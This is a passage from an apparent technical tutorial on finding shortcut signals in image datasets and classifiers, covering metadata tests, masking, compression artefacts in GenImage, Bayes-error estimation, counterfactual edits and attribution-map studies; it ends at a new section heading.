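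## Searching a dataset for signals tied to the label

The checks above apply to a signal that someone has already noticed. The organisers of PASCAL VOC overlooked the horse tags for years, so an audit also has to look for signals that nobody suspects. It should come before anyone trains the final model, while it is still possible to collect other images or store them differently. A sensible order is:

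1. Trace how people collected, stored and processed the images of each class.
2. Test whether the metadata, such as an image's date or source, predict the label.
3. Cover the part of the image that the label is about, and test whether a classifier can still predict the label.
4. Fit a simple model to file format, image size, colour and compression.
5. Compare a trial classifier's accuracy with an independent estimate of the best achievable accuracy.

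### Where each class came from

For each class, the auditor asks who took the pictures, where they were taken, what equipment was used, what file format they arrived in, and how they were then processed. Any difference between classes could create a shortcut signal.

Medical images often contain signals tied to the label because a patient's care leaves traces in the picture. Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019) review several cases in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*. One algorithm was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside cancerous lesions. Surgical ink marks on the skin raised another model's melanoma scores and caused more false positives. In hip X-rays, the scanner model and an "urgent" marking on the scan helped an algorithm detect fractures.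 An algorithm for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays could identify the hospital department and equipment, and it learned to associate portable X-ray machines with pneumonia.

Some of these traces probably reflect a clinician's earlier judgement. Doctors are more likely to measure a lesion that looks suspicious, and staff bring a portable machine to patients who are too ill to move. A classifier that relies on such a trace partly reproduces that judgement, so it may be of little use for patients no doctor has assessed.

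The problem is worse when each class comes from a different source. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, describe earlier work by DeGrave and colleagues on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. When the positive and negative images came from different sources, the model learned to recognise the source. It also used the lead markers that show how the patient was facing. A table of sources by class would reveal the link between source and class before training. If each source supplies only one class, the dataset has no conflicting images.

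### Testing the metadata

The next step is to fit a small model to the metadata alone. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues did this in *Mask of Truth* (2025) for five diagnoses in PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays. Their model received only the patient's birth year and sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body. They measured its AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The metadata model reached 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.77 for an enlarged heart, and 0.70 to 0.72 for the other three diagnoses.

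Age and sex can be legitimate evidence about a disease, so these scores don't prove that the dataset is flawed. But they do provide a baseline, since an image classifier with an AUC of 0.77 for an enlarged heart might have learned only these three facts.

Metadata can mislead an image classifier only if the classifier can infer it from the image. G-AUDIT, the auditing method in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), therefore measures the utility and detectability of each recorded attribute. Utility is how much information the attribute gives about the label, and detectability is how well a network can read the attribute from the image.

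Utility is the mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$:

$$\mathrm{MI}(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A).$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ measures uncertainty about the label, and $H(Y \mid A)$ measures the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. For two balanced classes, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. In the patch example, a patch that matches the label 95% of the time leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty, so its utility is 0.714. If the match rate is 60%, the utility is only 0.029. Drenkow and colleagues also rescale the measure and correct it for chance, so that attributes with different numbers of categories can be compared.

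To measure detectability, they train a network to predict the attribute from the image and calculate the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. They divide the dataset into several parts and predict the attribute for the images in each part with a network trained on the others. Every image therefore contributes to the result, but no network is tested on images it was trained on.

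This measurement can go wrong when the attribute and label are correlated. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method, by assigning each photograph in a skin dataset an invented yes/no value that was correlated with malignancy, without changing the photographs. Networks predicted this value much better than chance because they could recognise malignancy and infer the value from it. The value no longer appeared detectable when the researchers controlled for the label. G-AUDIT controls for the label by training a separate network on the images of each label, at least when the condition behind the label affects the image, as a disease does.

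Pavlak and colleagues also planted real artefacts in 36 combinations of type and correlation strength. Their test detected 32. The four it missed all used mild JPEG compression, which had almost no effect on the classifiers. Artefacts with higher utility generally caused larger losses when the correlation reversed. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger losses.

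Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, with the labels reduced to benign and malignant:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

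Year, height and width carry the greatest risk, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. The networks could infer the original height and width even though they received every image at the same size. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but had no utility for a classifier in this dataset.

With two balanced classes and a two-valued signal, a utility of 0.05 corresponds to an alignment rate of only about 63%. Drenkow and colleagues measured how much harm such a signal can do. They planted a fully visible marker with the same utility, trained a classifier, and tested it on images where the marker always pointed to the wrong label. AUC fell by about 0.2. This test is close to a worst case, since changing clinics would rarely reverse every marker.

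Lesser-known signals can matter more than the best-known ones. In HAM10000, another skin image collection drawn from two sites, Pavlak and colleagues found that the data source had higher utility and detectability than rulers or ink marks.

G-AUDIT can test only recorded attributes, so it would have missed the horse tags unless someone had listed them. It also can't distinguish shortcut signals from core content. A symptom of the disease could have high utility and detectability too, so Drenkow and colleagues leave that decision to experts in the field.

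### Covering the relevant region

In masking, the auditor covers the core content in every image and trains a classifier on what remains. If the classifier predicts the label well, the rest of the image contains information about the label. This method doesn't require a list of suspected signals.

Sourget and colleagues applied this to 93,203 PadChest images. They trained a convolutional network on each of five versions: the full images, images without the lungs, images without a rectangle containing the lungs, images of only the lungs, and images of only the rectangle. Removing the lungs along their outline still reveals their shape, while removing the rectangle hides it and also removes nearby structures such as the heart.

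Even with the whole rectangle removed, the networks reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for every diagnosis. They outperformed the metadata model on each one, so the remaining pixels apparently contained information beyond age, sex and viewing direction. Networks trained on full images also did better on test images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs.

A radiology resident looked at a sample of the masked images and found two of the 35 cases of disease in images without the relevant region. One was an enlarged heart that the lung mask had left visible. The networks were therefore using something that a doctor would not normally use. This is strong evidence of shortcut signals, but it doesn't identify them, and some diseases may have real effects outside the lungs that people can't see.

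A test on X-rays from another collection was less conclusive. Networks trained on images without the lungs scored close to chance, as expected if their signals were specific to PadChest. But networks trained only on the lungs often did too, so the new collection may have been too different from PadChest.

The same researchers repeated the experiment with glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They used Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 photographs from three cameras:

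| Images for training and testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Full image | 0.68 |
| Disc removed | 0.58 |
| Rectangle around the disc removed | 0.44 |

With the disc removed, the networks did little better than chance, so masking gave no sign of a shortcut outside the disc. Another test suggested a shortcut inside it: when the researchers enlarged the visible disc region in only one class, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried. The networks evidently responded to the region's size, although disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Masking cannot detect a signal within the part of the image assumed to be relevant.

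### A model of file properties

Some signals are spread over the whole image, so no mask can isolate them. To look for these, the auditor records simple properties of each file, such as its format, width, height, size in bytes, compression quality, average colour and sharpness. The auditor then trains a logistic regression or a small decision tree to predict the label from these properties and tests it on held-out images. If it does better than chance, the auditor can remove one property at a time to see which ones matter.

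A signal that predicts the label well may be a real feature of the class or a shortcut. Average colour might help to recognise frogs because frogs are often green. File format can't be part of what makes something a frog, so it is a shortcut if it predicts the label.

### GenImage and JPEG compression

GenImage is a large dataset for training and testing detectors of AI-generated images. Its real photographs come from ImageNet and its generated images from eight generators, including Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Researchers usually train a detector on one generator's images and test it on images from the others.

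Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fake or JPEG?* that the real photographs in GenImage are JPEG files and the generated images are PNG files. A program that only checked the file format would therefore classify every image correctly. JPEG saves space by discarding detail, which leaves small traces in the pixels, while PNG keeps every pixel value.

A neural network receives an image's pixels but not its file name, so the researchers tested whether detectors had learned the compression traces. They trained ResNet50 networks on the original dataset and then compressed the test images. Even light compression, at quality 95 out of 100, made the detectors classify many generated images as real. The detectors may have learned to associate compression with real photographs, or compression may have erased the traces that generators leave.

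To distinguish these explanations, Grommelt and colleagues used uncompressed real photographs of faces from another dataset, FFHQ. These contain no generator traces for compression to erase. The detector trained on Midjourney images gave these results:

| Compression of the real photographs | Correctly classified as real |
|---|---|
| None (PNG) | 80.45% |
| JPEG quality 95 | 94.84% |
| JPEG quality 90 | 98.93% |
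| JPEG quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG quality 60 | 100.0% |

Compression alone made the detector more likely to classify a photograph as real. The detector must have learned something else too, since it correctly classified most of the uncompressed photographs as real. Image size can't explain this, because the photographs had the same dimensions as Midjourney's images.

Image size was a second shortcut signal in GenImage. Each generator produces images of one size, from 128×128 pixels for BigGAN to 1024×1024 for Midjourney, while the real photographs vary. The detectors resize every image to 224×224, which leaves traces that depend on the original size. Grommelt and colleagues tested for this with detectors trained on images of a single compression quality. The BigGAN detector made most of its errors on very small real photographs, and the Midjourney detector did worse on large ones. Both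 groups of photographs were close in size to the generated images used to train that detector.

The researchers then retrained the detectors without these differences. First they kept only the real photographs with JPEG quality 96 and compressed the generated images to the same quality. When they tested on images compressed at quality 95, average accuracy across generators rose from 53.91% to 67.17%. At quality 60, it rose from 50.58% to 55.07%, which is still not much better than guessing.

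They then also matched image size, which was practical only for the three generators with 512×512 images. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across generators rose from 71.68% to 82.74% for ResNet50, and from 74.09% to 85.83% for Swin-T, a type of vision transformer. The comparison isn't exact, because only the retrained detectors were tested on generated images compressed at quality 96. The original detectors would probably have done worse on those images, so this difference is unlikely to explain the gain.

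Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 percentage points on images from Wukong, a generator that produces images of the same size. Part of their earlier success apparently came from recognising that size.

GenImage is not unusual. Grommelt and colleagues compared six datasets for detecting generated images, and in all of them most or all of the real photographs had been JPEG-compressed, while none of the generated images had. One dataset stored the compressed photographs as PNG files, so checking the file format would not have revealed the difference. An audit therefore also has to look for compression traces in the pixels.

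### Detectors that never trained on the dataset

A difference in file format can distort a test even if the detector could not have learned it. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) examines detectors that score images with an existing network and don't train on labeled examples. One type measures how accurately part of Stable Diffusion can reconstruct an image. Another measures how much adding a little noise to an image changes a network's representation of it.

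Re-encoding 1,500 GenImage images (800 real and 700 generated) as JPEG files at quality 95 changed each detector's overall AUC by at most 0.01. This small effect doesn't conflict with the findings of Grommelt and colleagues, because their detectors were trained on the biased data.

Re-encoding had more effect on the apparent robustness to compression. In the original files, one reconstruction detector seemed to improve under heavy compression, from 0.740 to 0.762. After re-encoding, it improved only half as much, from 0.749 to 0.760, and almost all of the increase came from BigGAN images. Heavy compression had changed the generated images more than the real ones, which were already compressed. A robustness test can therefore be misleading if the classes have different compression histories.

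Re-encoding may not make those histories identical, since the real photographs have then been JPEG-compressed twice and the generated images once. Grommelt and colleagues warn that a second compression changes an image again, so a trained detector might still find a difference.

### Contrast and sharpness in COVID-19 X-rays

Contrast and sharpness are harder to audit than file format because doctors also need them to see disease. To isolate these signals from disease, Zhang and colleagues randomly divided 46,894 chest X-rays without any findings into two groups. They changed the contrast of one group and trained a network to tell the groups apart. Since no image showed disease, the network could learn only contrast. They trained another network on sharpness in the same way.

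Before using these networks, the researchers tested them on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan. Positive and negative patients there came from the same hospitals and period, so image quality was unlikely to differ between the two groups. Several versions of the networks had AUCs of 0.47 to 0.56, close to chance. When the researchers added a difference in contrast or sharpness between the classes, the networks separated them perfectly.

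They then applied the networks to other collections. In COVIDx, a public dataset that combines X-rays from several sources, contrast alone separated positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.81, and sharpness alone with 0.84. In three collections assembled by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on test images from COVIDx, but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three other collections. A classifier trained on the Henry Ford data had an AUC of 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. The audit had already identified COVIDx as the risky dataset without using either classifier. Contrast and sharpness may not have caused the whole drop, because COVIDx may contain other shortcut signals.

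The method also revealed differences between real X-rays and synthetic ones from an image generator called RoentGen. The contrast network had an AUC of 0.05, which is so far below 0.5 that it means the network separated the two groups almost perfectly but ranked them in the opposite order. Adding synthetic images to only one class could therefore create a new shortcut signal.

### Estimating the best achievable accuracy

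The last check compares a trial classifier with an independent estimate of the accuracy ceiling. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, propose a simple estimator for two classes. It requires a soft label $\eta_i$ for each image, which is the posterior probability of the first class. The best classifier is wrong about image $i$ with probability $\min(\eta_i, 1-\eta_i)$, and the estimated Bayes error is the average of these values:

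$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(\eta_i,\, 1-\eta_i).$$

For example, suppose we have soft labels for five pictures that may or may not show a horse:

| Picture | Probability of a horse, $\eta$ | Best guess | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | Horse | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.90 | Horse | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.60 | Horse | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.20 | No horse | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.05 | No horse | 0.05 |

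The last column adds up to 0.77, so the estimated Bayes error is $0.77/5 = 15.4\%$ and the estimated ceiling is 84.6%. More than half of the error comes from the third picture.

The calculation doesn't require the images or a trained model. Five soft labels are far too few for a reliable estimate, but Ishida and colleagues prove a bound under which 10,000 exact soft labels would give an estimate within about 0.7 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence.

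Nobody knows the exact soft labels of real photographs. People often estimate them by asking many people to label each picture and using the share who choose each class. Small groups make the estimated error too low. If two people independently label a 50–50 picture, they agree half the time. When they agree, the estimated error is zero, so the estimate averages 0.25 instead of the correct 0.5. With only one label per picture, the estimated error is always zero.

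Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, prove that having a limited number of independent labels can only lower the average estimate of the optimal error. They also show that this effect is small when most pictures are clear. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 labels per picture, it is at most 0.28 percentage points.

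The estimate can help find shortcut signals because people usually judge the core content. In the patch example, soft labels from people who looked only at the silhouettes would ideally give a ceiling of 90%, so 97% accuracy would suggest that a classifier used a shortcut. If the labellers also relied on the patch, the estimate would include its effect and the comparison would not reveal the shortcut.

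A classifier can use a shortcut signal and still score below the estimated content-only ceiling, so a score below the ceiling doesn't show that the dataset is free of shortcuts. If the ceiling is close to 100%, no classifier can exceed it by much. Comparing accuracy with the ceiling is therefore most useful when the content is often ambiguous, as in many medical images.

### When a classifier beats the estimate

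Ishida and colleagues tried their estimator on CIFAR-10, using soft labels from CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labeled each test picture. They combined the ten classes into two groups in four different ways, and each time a vision transformer made fewer errors than the estimated minimum. Ushio and colleagues give the transformer's error rate for separating animals from vehicles as 0.05%, or about five mistakes in 10,000 pictures.

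No classifier can have an error rate below the Bayes error, so something was wrong with the comparison. Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the transformer had benefited from test pictures that duplicated training pictures. They tested the transformer on a version of CIFAR-10 without the duplicates, and then on a new set of pictures collected in a similar way. Its error rate rose but stayed below the estimated Bayes error.

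The more likely explanation is how people labeled the images. The CIFAR-10 team searched the internet for pictures of each class, shrank them to 32×32 pixels, and asked people to remove those with the wrong label. The recorded labels therefore came mainly from the searches that found the full-size pictures. The people who labeled CIFAR-10H saw only the tiny versions and had to choose among ten classes. They were often unsure, which made the estimated error too high.

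The transformer was also given the tiny versions, but people can be less certain about a picture than its pixels justify. A 32×32 image may contain enough detail for a network to identify an animal that most people can't make out. The votes in CIFAR-10H describe how people label small pictures, not the posterior for CIFAR-10's recorded labels.

Ishida and colleagues also replaced the recorded test labels with labels drawn from the votes. The transformer's error rate was then equal to the estimate or slightly higher. This result supports the estimator but provides little information about the transformer, because no classifier can, on average, have a lower error rate than the estimate when the test labels come from the same votes.

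Ushio and colleagues propose a correction that uses the recorded labels. Their method, isotonic calibration, keeps the order of the soft labels but changes their values:

1. Sort the pictures from the lowest soft label to the highest.
2. Find the values that fit the recorded labels best, measured by squared error, without ever decreasing along the list.
3. Use these values in the formula for the Bayes error.

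Suppose the five pictures above, sorted this way, have the recorded labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means a horse. The values must never fall along the sequence, but the second label is higher than the third, so the method replaces both with their average. The calibrated values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, which give an estimated error of 20%. With only five pictures, this figure is again just an illustration.

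On CIFAR-10, calibration brought the estimate much closer to the transformer's error rate. The method requires the soft labels to rank the pictures correctly, or nearly so. It can correct for people who are consistently too cautious, but not for people who misjudge which pictures are difficult. The calibration method also matters, because one that assigned 0.5 to every picture in a balanced dataset would be perfectly calibrated but would give an estimated error of 50% even if the classes were completely distinct. Ushio and colleagues' theory covers only two classes.

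If a classifier exceeds the estimated best accuracy, the result is worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the classifier uses a shortcut. The auditor should first check whether the labelers saw the same images as the classifier, whether the test set contains copies of training images, and whether the difference is larger than the sampling error. If none of these explains the result, the auditor should next examine the metadata and file properties of the images that people found ambiguous but the classifier labeled correctly.

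## Testing whether a trained classifier relies on a signal

A dataset audit finds signals that a classifier could use, but two networks trained on the same images can differ in whether they use them. The most direct test is to change only the signal in an image and see whether the prediction changes. If the signal is unknown, other methods can suggest candidates, which then need the same test.

### Accuracy by group

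If the test images have labels for the signal as well as the class, the tester can compare accuracy on aligned and conflicting images. In the patch example at $\rho = 0.95$, the best rule gets 99.2% of aligned images right and 55.3% of conflicting ones.

This comparison can be imprecise because a same-distribution test set contains few conflicting images. Among 1,000 test images, there are only about 50. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images is

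$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.553 \times 0.447}{50}} = 0.070,$$

or 7 percentage points. Repeated tests of this size would usually give an accuracy between about 41% and 69%. That is precise enough to distinguish this classifier from the content-only rule, which scores 90% on conflicting images. Weak reliance is harder to detect. The best rule for $\rho = 0.60$ scores 86.9% on conflicting images, and its 3-point difference from the content-only rule is smaller than the standard error of 4.8 points.

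Reducing the standard error from 7 points to 1 would take about 2,500 conflicting images. At $\rho = 0.95$, a test set would need about 49,000 images to include that many, but a balanced test set, in which half the images conflict, would need only 5,000.

Conflicting images may be harder for other reasons, so even a precisely measured gap doesn't prove that the signal caused it. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, by Weng, Pegios and colleagues, gives the example of chest X-rays in which pacemakers and text markers usually appear together. Group accuracies can't show which of the two the classifier is using.

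### Adding and removing the signal

Editing the signal in an image avoids this problem because the rest of the image stays the same. The study that found the horse tags tested its classifier this way.

Editing also makes use of every image in the test set, not just the conflicting ones. In the patch example, suppose the tester moves each patch to the other corner. The best rule for $\rho = 0.95$ then changes its prediction on 44% of images, with a standard error of 1.6 points for 1,000 images. The rule for $\rho = 0.60$ changes about 56 predictions out of 1,000, while the content-only rule changes none. Editing therefore clearly reveals weak reliance that the group test would probably miss.

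Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned the test into a score for signals that point to one class, $j$. They take images without the signal that the classifier $f$ does not assign to class $j$, and calculate the fraction that it assigns to $j$ once they add the signal:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big[f(x_{\text{with signal}}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big].$$

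In the experiments, a score above 0.85 meant that a model relied on the signal, and scores below 0.1 for every class and planted signal meant that it did not.

The tester should record changes in the predicted probability as well as in the predicted label, because a signal can change a classifier's confidence without changing the label. The 80% patch did this on the round and long silhouettes.

An edit can also have side effects, such as a smudge where a tag was erased or a pasted patch that covers part of the object. One control for these effects is to make an irrelevant edit of the same size in the same place. Another is to test the original edit on a classifier trained without the signal.

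### Counterfactual images from diffusion models

A white patch is easy to paste in, but removing a pacemaker from an X-ray requires filling in the anatomy behind it. Weng and colleagues do this with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from noise and removes it in small steps. Their method, FastDiME, produces a counterfactual image, which shows what the X-ray would have looked like without the pacemaker:

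1. Train a diffusion model on the X-rays, and train a separate classifier to recognise pacemakers.
2. Add noise to an X-ray until it partly hides the picture.
3. Remove the noise step by step. At each step, adjust the image so that the pacemaker classifier becomes less likely to find a pacemaker, with a penalty for departing from the original.
4. In the second half of this process, restrict the changes to the regions that already differ clearly from the original.
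5. Give the original and the counterfactual to the diagnostic classifier under test, and compare its predictions.

An earlier method, DiME, generated a complete clean image at every step to work out the next adjustment. FastDiME uses a quick estimate of that image instead, which cut the time for 1,000 face photographs from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

To check that the test measures reliance, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers on data with alignment rates of 100%, 75% and 50%. They then took a balanced set of test images, removed the signal where it was present and added it where it was absent. The table gives the average absolute change in predicted probability.

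| Task and signal | Trained at 100% | Trained at 75% | Trained at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change grew with the alignment rate in all four tasks. It was not zero even at 50%, where the signal gives no information about the label, so a change of 0.12 doesn't by itself show a shortcut.

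The direction of the change is more informative. For the classifier trained on balanced pacemaker data, the increases and decreases almost cancelled out. For the one trained at 100%, removing a pacemaker lowered the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. Trying both edits is also useful because their effects can differ in size. With chest drains at 100%, removal lowered the probability of a collapsed lung by only 0.04, while addition raised it by 0.22.

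The main risk is that the generator changes the disease along with the signal, because it may have learned their correlation too. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by restricting where the image could change and, for medical images, by training the signal classifier only on patients with the disease. Some counterfactuals still changed more than intended. The method also suits small, local signals better than differences in contrast or sharpness across the whole image.

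### What a network encodes and what it uses

Another approach is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute, such as the patient's sex, from the network's internal features. If the probe is accurate, the network encodes the attribute, but the network's own predictions may not depend on it.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, demonstrate the difference between encoding a signal and relying on it. They trained one ResNet50 to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays where sex almost always matched the diagnosis, and another on balanced data. A probe could read sex from both networks, with AUCs of 0.924 and 0.909 respectively, but the one trained on balanced data had a much higher worst-group accuracy.

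Brown and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 for whether a model uses an attribute, such as a patient's age or sex, as a shortcut. As Weng and colleagues describe it, the tester retrains the model several times, using an extra output that predicts the attribute to vary how strongly the model encodes it, and then compares the errors of each version. If the differences in error between patient groups grow as the encoding gets stronger, the model probably uses the attribute as a shortcut. If they stay the same, the encoding is probably not causing them. According to Achara and colleagues, Brown's group found that clinical models often encode age or sex, but that this doesn't always lead to unfair predictions. Because the test requires retraining, it evaluates a training method more than any one finished model.

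Probes can also miss an attribute. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) compared 13 detectors that work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes to represent images. They tested 12 of the detectors on synthetic embeddings with a known difference between two groups. Three detectors reported a shortcut every time, even when the groups did not differ. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree eliminated the false alarms but made the test less sensitive. When the groups differed by 0.2 standard deviations in the affected dimensions, only five detectors reported a shortcut.

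On real chest X-rays, linear probes detected sex but missed race, while several other detectors reported both. The evidence for race is weaker than this suggests, because in one of the two X-ray collections only five of 13 detectors reported it, and three of those five always report a shortcut. Cajas and colleagues caution that a model can encode an attribute without relying on it. Their detectors need labels for the attribute, so they can't find a signal that nobody has thought of.

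### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each pixel by its influence on the prediction. It seems well suited to finding unknown signals because the tester doesn't have to specify what to look for. Unlike masking images before training, this method tests the trained classifier itself.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this idea by planting three signals in images: a hospital tag, a stripe pattern and a blurred background. In one task, models sorted hand X-rays into five bone-age categories, and only the images of children before puberty contained the signal. The other tasks used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The researchers used the spurious score to confirm which models relied on a signal, then compared four ways of making attribution maps.

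They measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the signal. The similarity measure equals 1 for identical images and is close to 0 for unrelated ones. When a model relied on the tag and the X-ray of the hand contained it, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. Their maps therefore showed a visible signal fairly well to someone who had chosen the right images. The maps did not reliably reveal the blur, even when the tester knew about it.

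The maps also gave false alarms. For models that did not rely on the tag, maps of tagged hand X-rays scored between 0.46 and 0.61, and maps of tagged dog photographs scored between 0.73 and 0.81. A highlighted tag is therefore not enough to show that a classifier uses it. Guided backpropagation showed real dependence most clearly, but it was also the most prone to false alarms on the X-rays.

If the inspected images don't contain the tag, no map can highlight it. For such images, the researchers compared maps from models that relied on the tag with maps from models that didn't. Three of the four methods gave similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps differed. But a tester who has only the faulty model can't make this comparison.

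Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw attribution maps from a method called SmoothGrad. Others saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that the user defines with examples. The table gives the median ratings for models that relied on a planted signal.

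| Explanation | Participants not told about possible signals | Participants told about them |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

The explanations seem to have made people more cautious, but only those who saw TCAV results and knew about the possible signals rejected the faulty model. TCAV can only test concepts that someone has already named, so it can't replace a search for unknown signals.

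Attribution maps can reveal an unexpected signal, as they did with the horse tags, if the signal is visible and appears in the inspected pictures.

### Grouping and comparing maps

Someone who inspects only a few maps might miss a signal that affects a fifth of the horse pictures. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in their study of the horse tags, shrinks the maps and clusters similar ones. A person then inspects the clusters, which is quicker than inspecting every map. In horse pictures, for example, maps that highlight the bottom edge could form their own cluster. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, point out that a person still has to decide what each cluster means, because SpRAy doesn't separate shortcuts from core content.

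OSCAR (Achara et al., 2025) makes this separation by comparing three networks: the classifier under test, one trained on the same task with balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute. It divides each network's attribution maps into regions and ranks the regions by importance across the test set. A partial correlation then measures how similar the rankings of the tested network and the attribute network are after accounting for what both share with the balanced network. A high value suggests that the tested network uses the same regions as the attribute network for reasons the task doesn't explain.

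The researchers tried this on hair colour in celebrity photographs, with gender as the attribute, and on fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with sex as the attribute. When 99.5% of the training images were aligned, the partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97. As they raised the share of conflicting images to 40%, the correlation fell to around zero for the X-rays and became negative for the photographs.

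They also checked whether these regions affected the predictions. In a ResNet50 trained on the photographs, they weakened the features from regions linked to gender and strengthened those from regions linked to hair colour. Worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, but averaged 21.1% when they shuffled the regions. On chest X-rays, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy by about 4 points for one network and lowered it by 1 point for another. The evidence that OSCAR finds the right regions is therefore strong for the photographs but weak for the X-rays, where the signs of a patient's sex may be spread over much of the image.

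OSCAR only partly addresses the criticism by Adebayo and colleagues. Its regions don't have to mean anything to a human, so it can handle signals that people can't see. But the tester still has to name the attribute, label it and train a network on balanced data. Anyone who can do this could also measure group accuracy directly. OSCAR's main additional benefit is showing where in the image the signal may be.

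Averaging over a whole dataset can hide signals that appear in different places in different images. Achara and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated OSCAR's maps for each image and sorted them into eight recurring patterns, called shortcut groups. They measured each group's error rate on half of the test images and used those rates to rank the other half by risk. Across five datasets and two architectures, the riskiest 20% of images contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of the errors, compared with the 20% that random selection would find.

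A simpler score found more errors in nine of the ten comparisons. It measures how closely the tested network's map matches the balanced network's map after allowing for the attribute network, and images with the lowest match rank as riskiest. The table gives the percentage of errors in the riskiest fifth for vision transformers. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue, and its signal is the hospital that supplied them.

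| Dataset | Shortcut groups | Low match with balanced network | High match with attribute network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 63.5% | 64.8% | 36.5% |
| CheXpert | 57.1% | 60.8% | 27.8% |
| Waterbirds | 48.1% | 46.2% | 29.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 43.4% | 55.3% | 17.1% |
| ISIC 2019 | 40.2% | 44.2% | 20.7% |

The last column measures a shortcut most directly, but it did little better than random selection on two of the datasets and slightly worse on Camelyon17. So the method seems to find errors mainly by detecting where the network fails to use the core content. This is useful for choosing images to review, but it doesn't show that a shortcut caused each error.

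### Searching ImageNet class by class

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for shortcut signals without starting from a list of suspected ones. For each class, they applied principal component analysis to the network's last features, weighted by their contribution to that class. This identifies the main ways the class's training images differ from one another. One component for "hummingbird" corresponded to bird feeders, which were clearly visible in 15% of the training images.

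The researchers then used the network to generate a picture for each of the 128 strongest components, changing a plain grey image until it strongly activated the component. They kept the ten pictures that the network most confidently assigned to the class. A person checked whether each picture mainly showed something other than the class object, and whether the training images that most strongly activated the component did too. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person reviewed the results, 322 signals remained in 233 classes.

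To confirm that these signals affected predictions, the researchers collected real photographs that contained a signal but not the class object. Several networks classified bird feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. Some classified bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. These photographs are good evidence of reliance because they show the signal alone in a natural setting.

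The search used a network trained to resist small adversarial changes, because an ordinary network would have turned the grey image into meaningless noise. Many of the signals also misled ordinary networks, so they probably came mainly from the training data.

### Filtering frequencies

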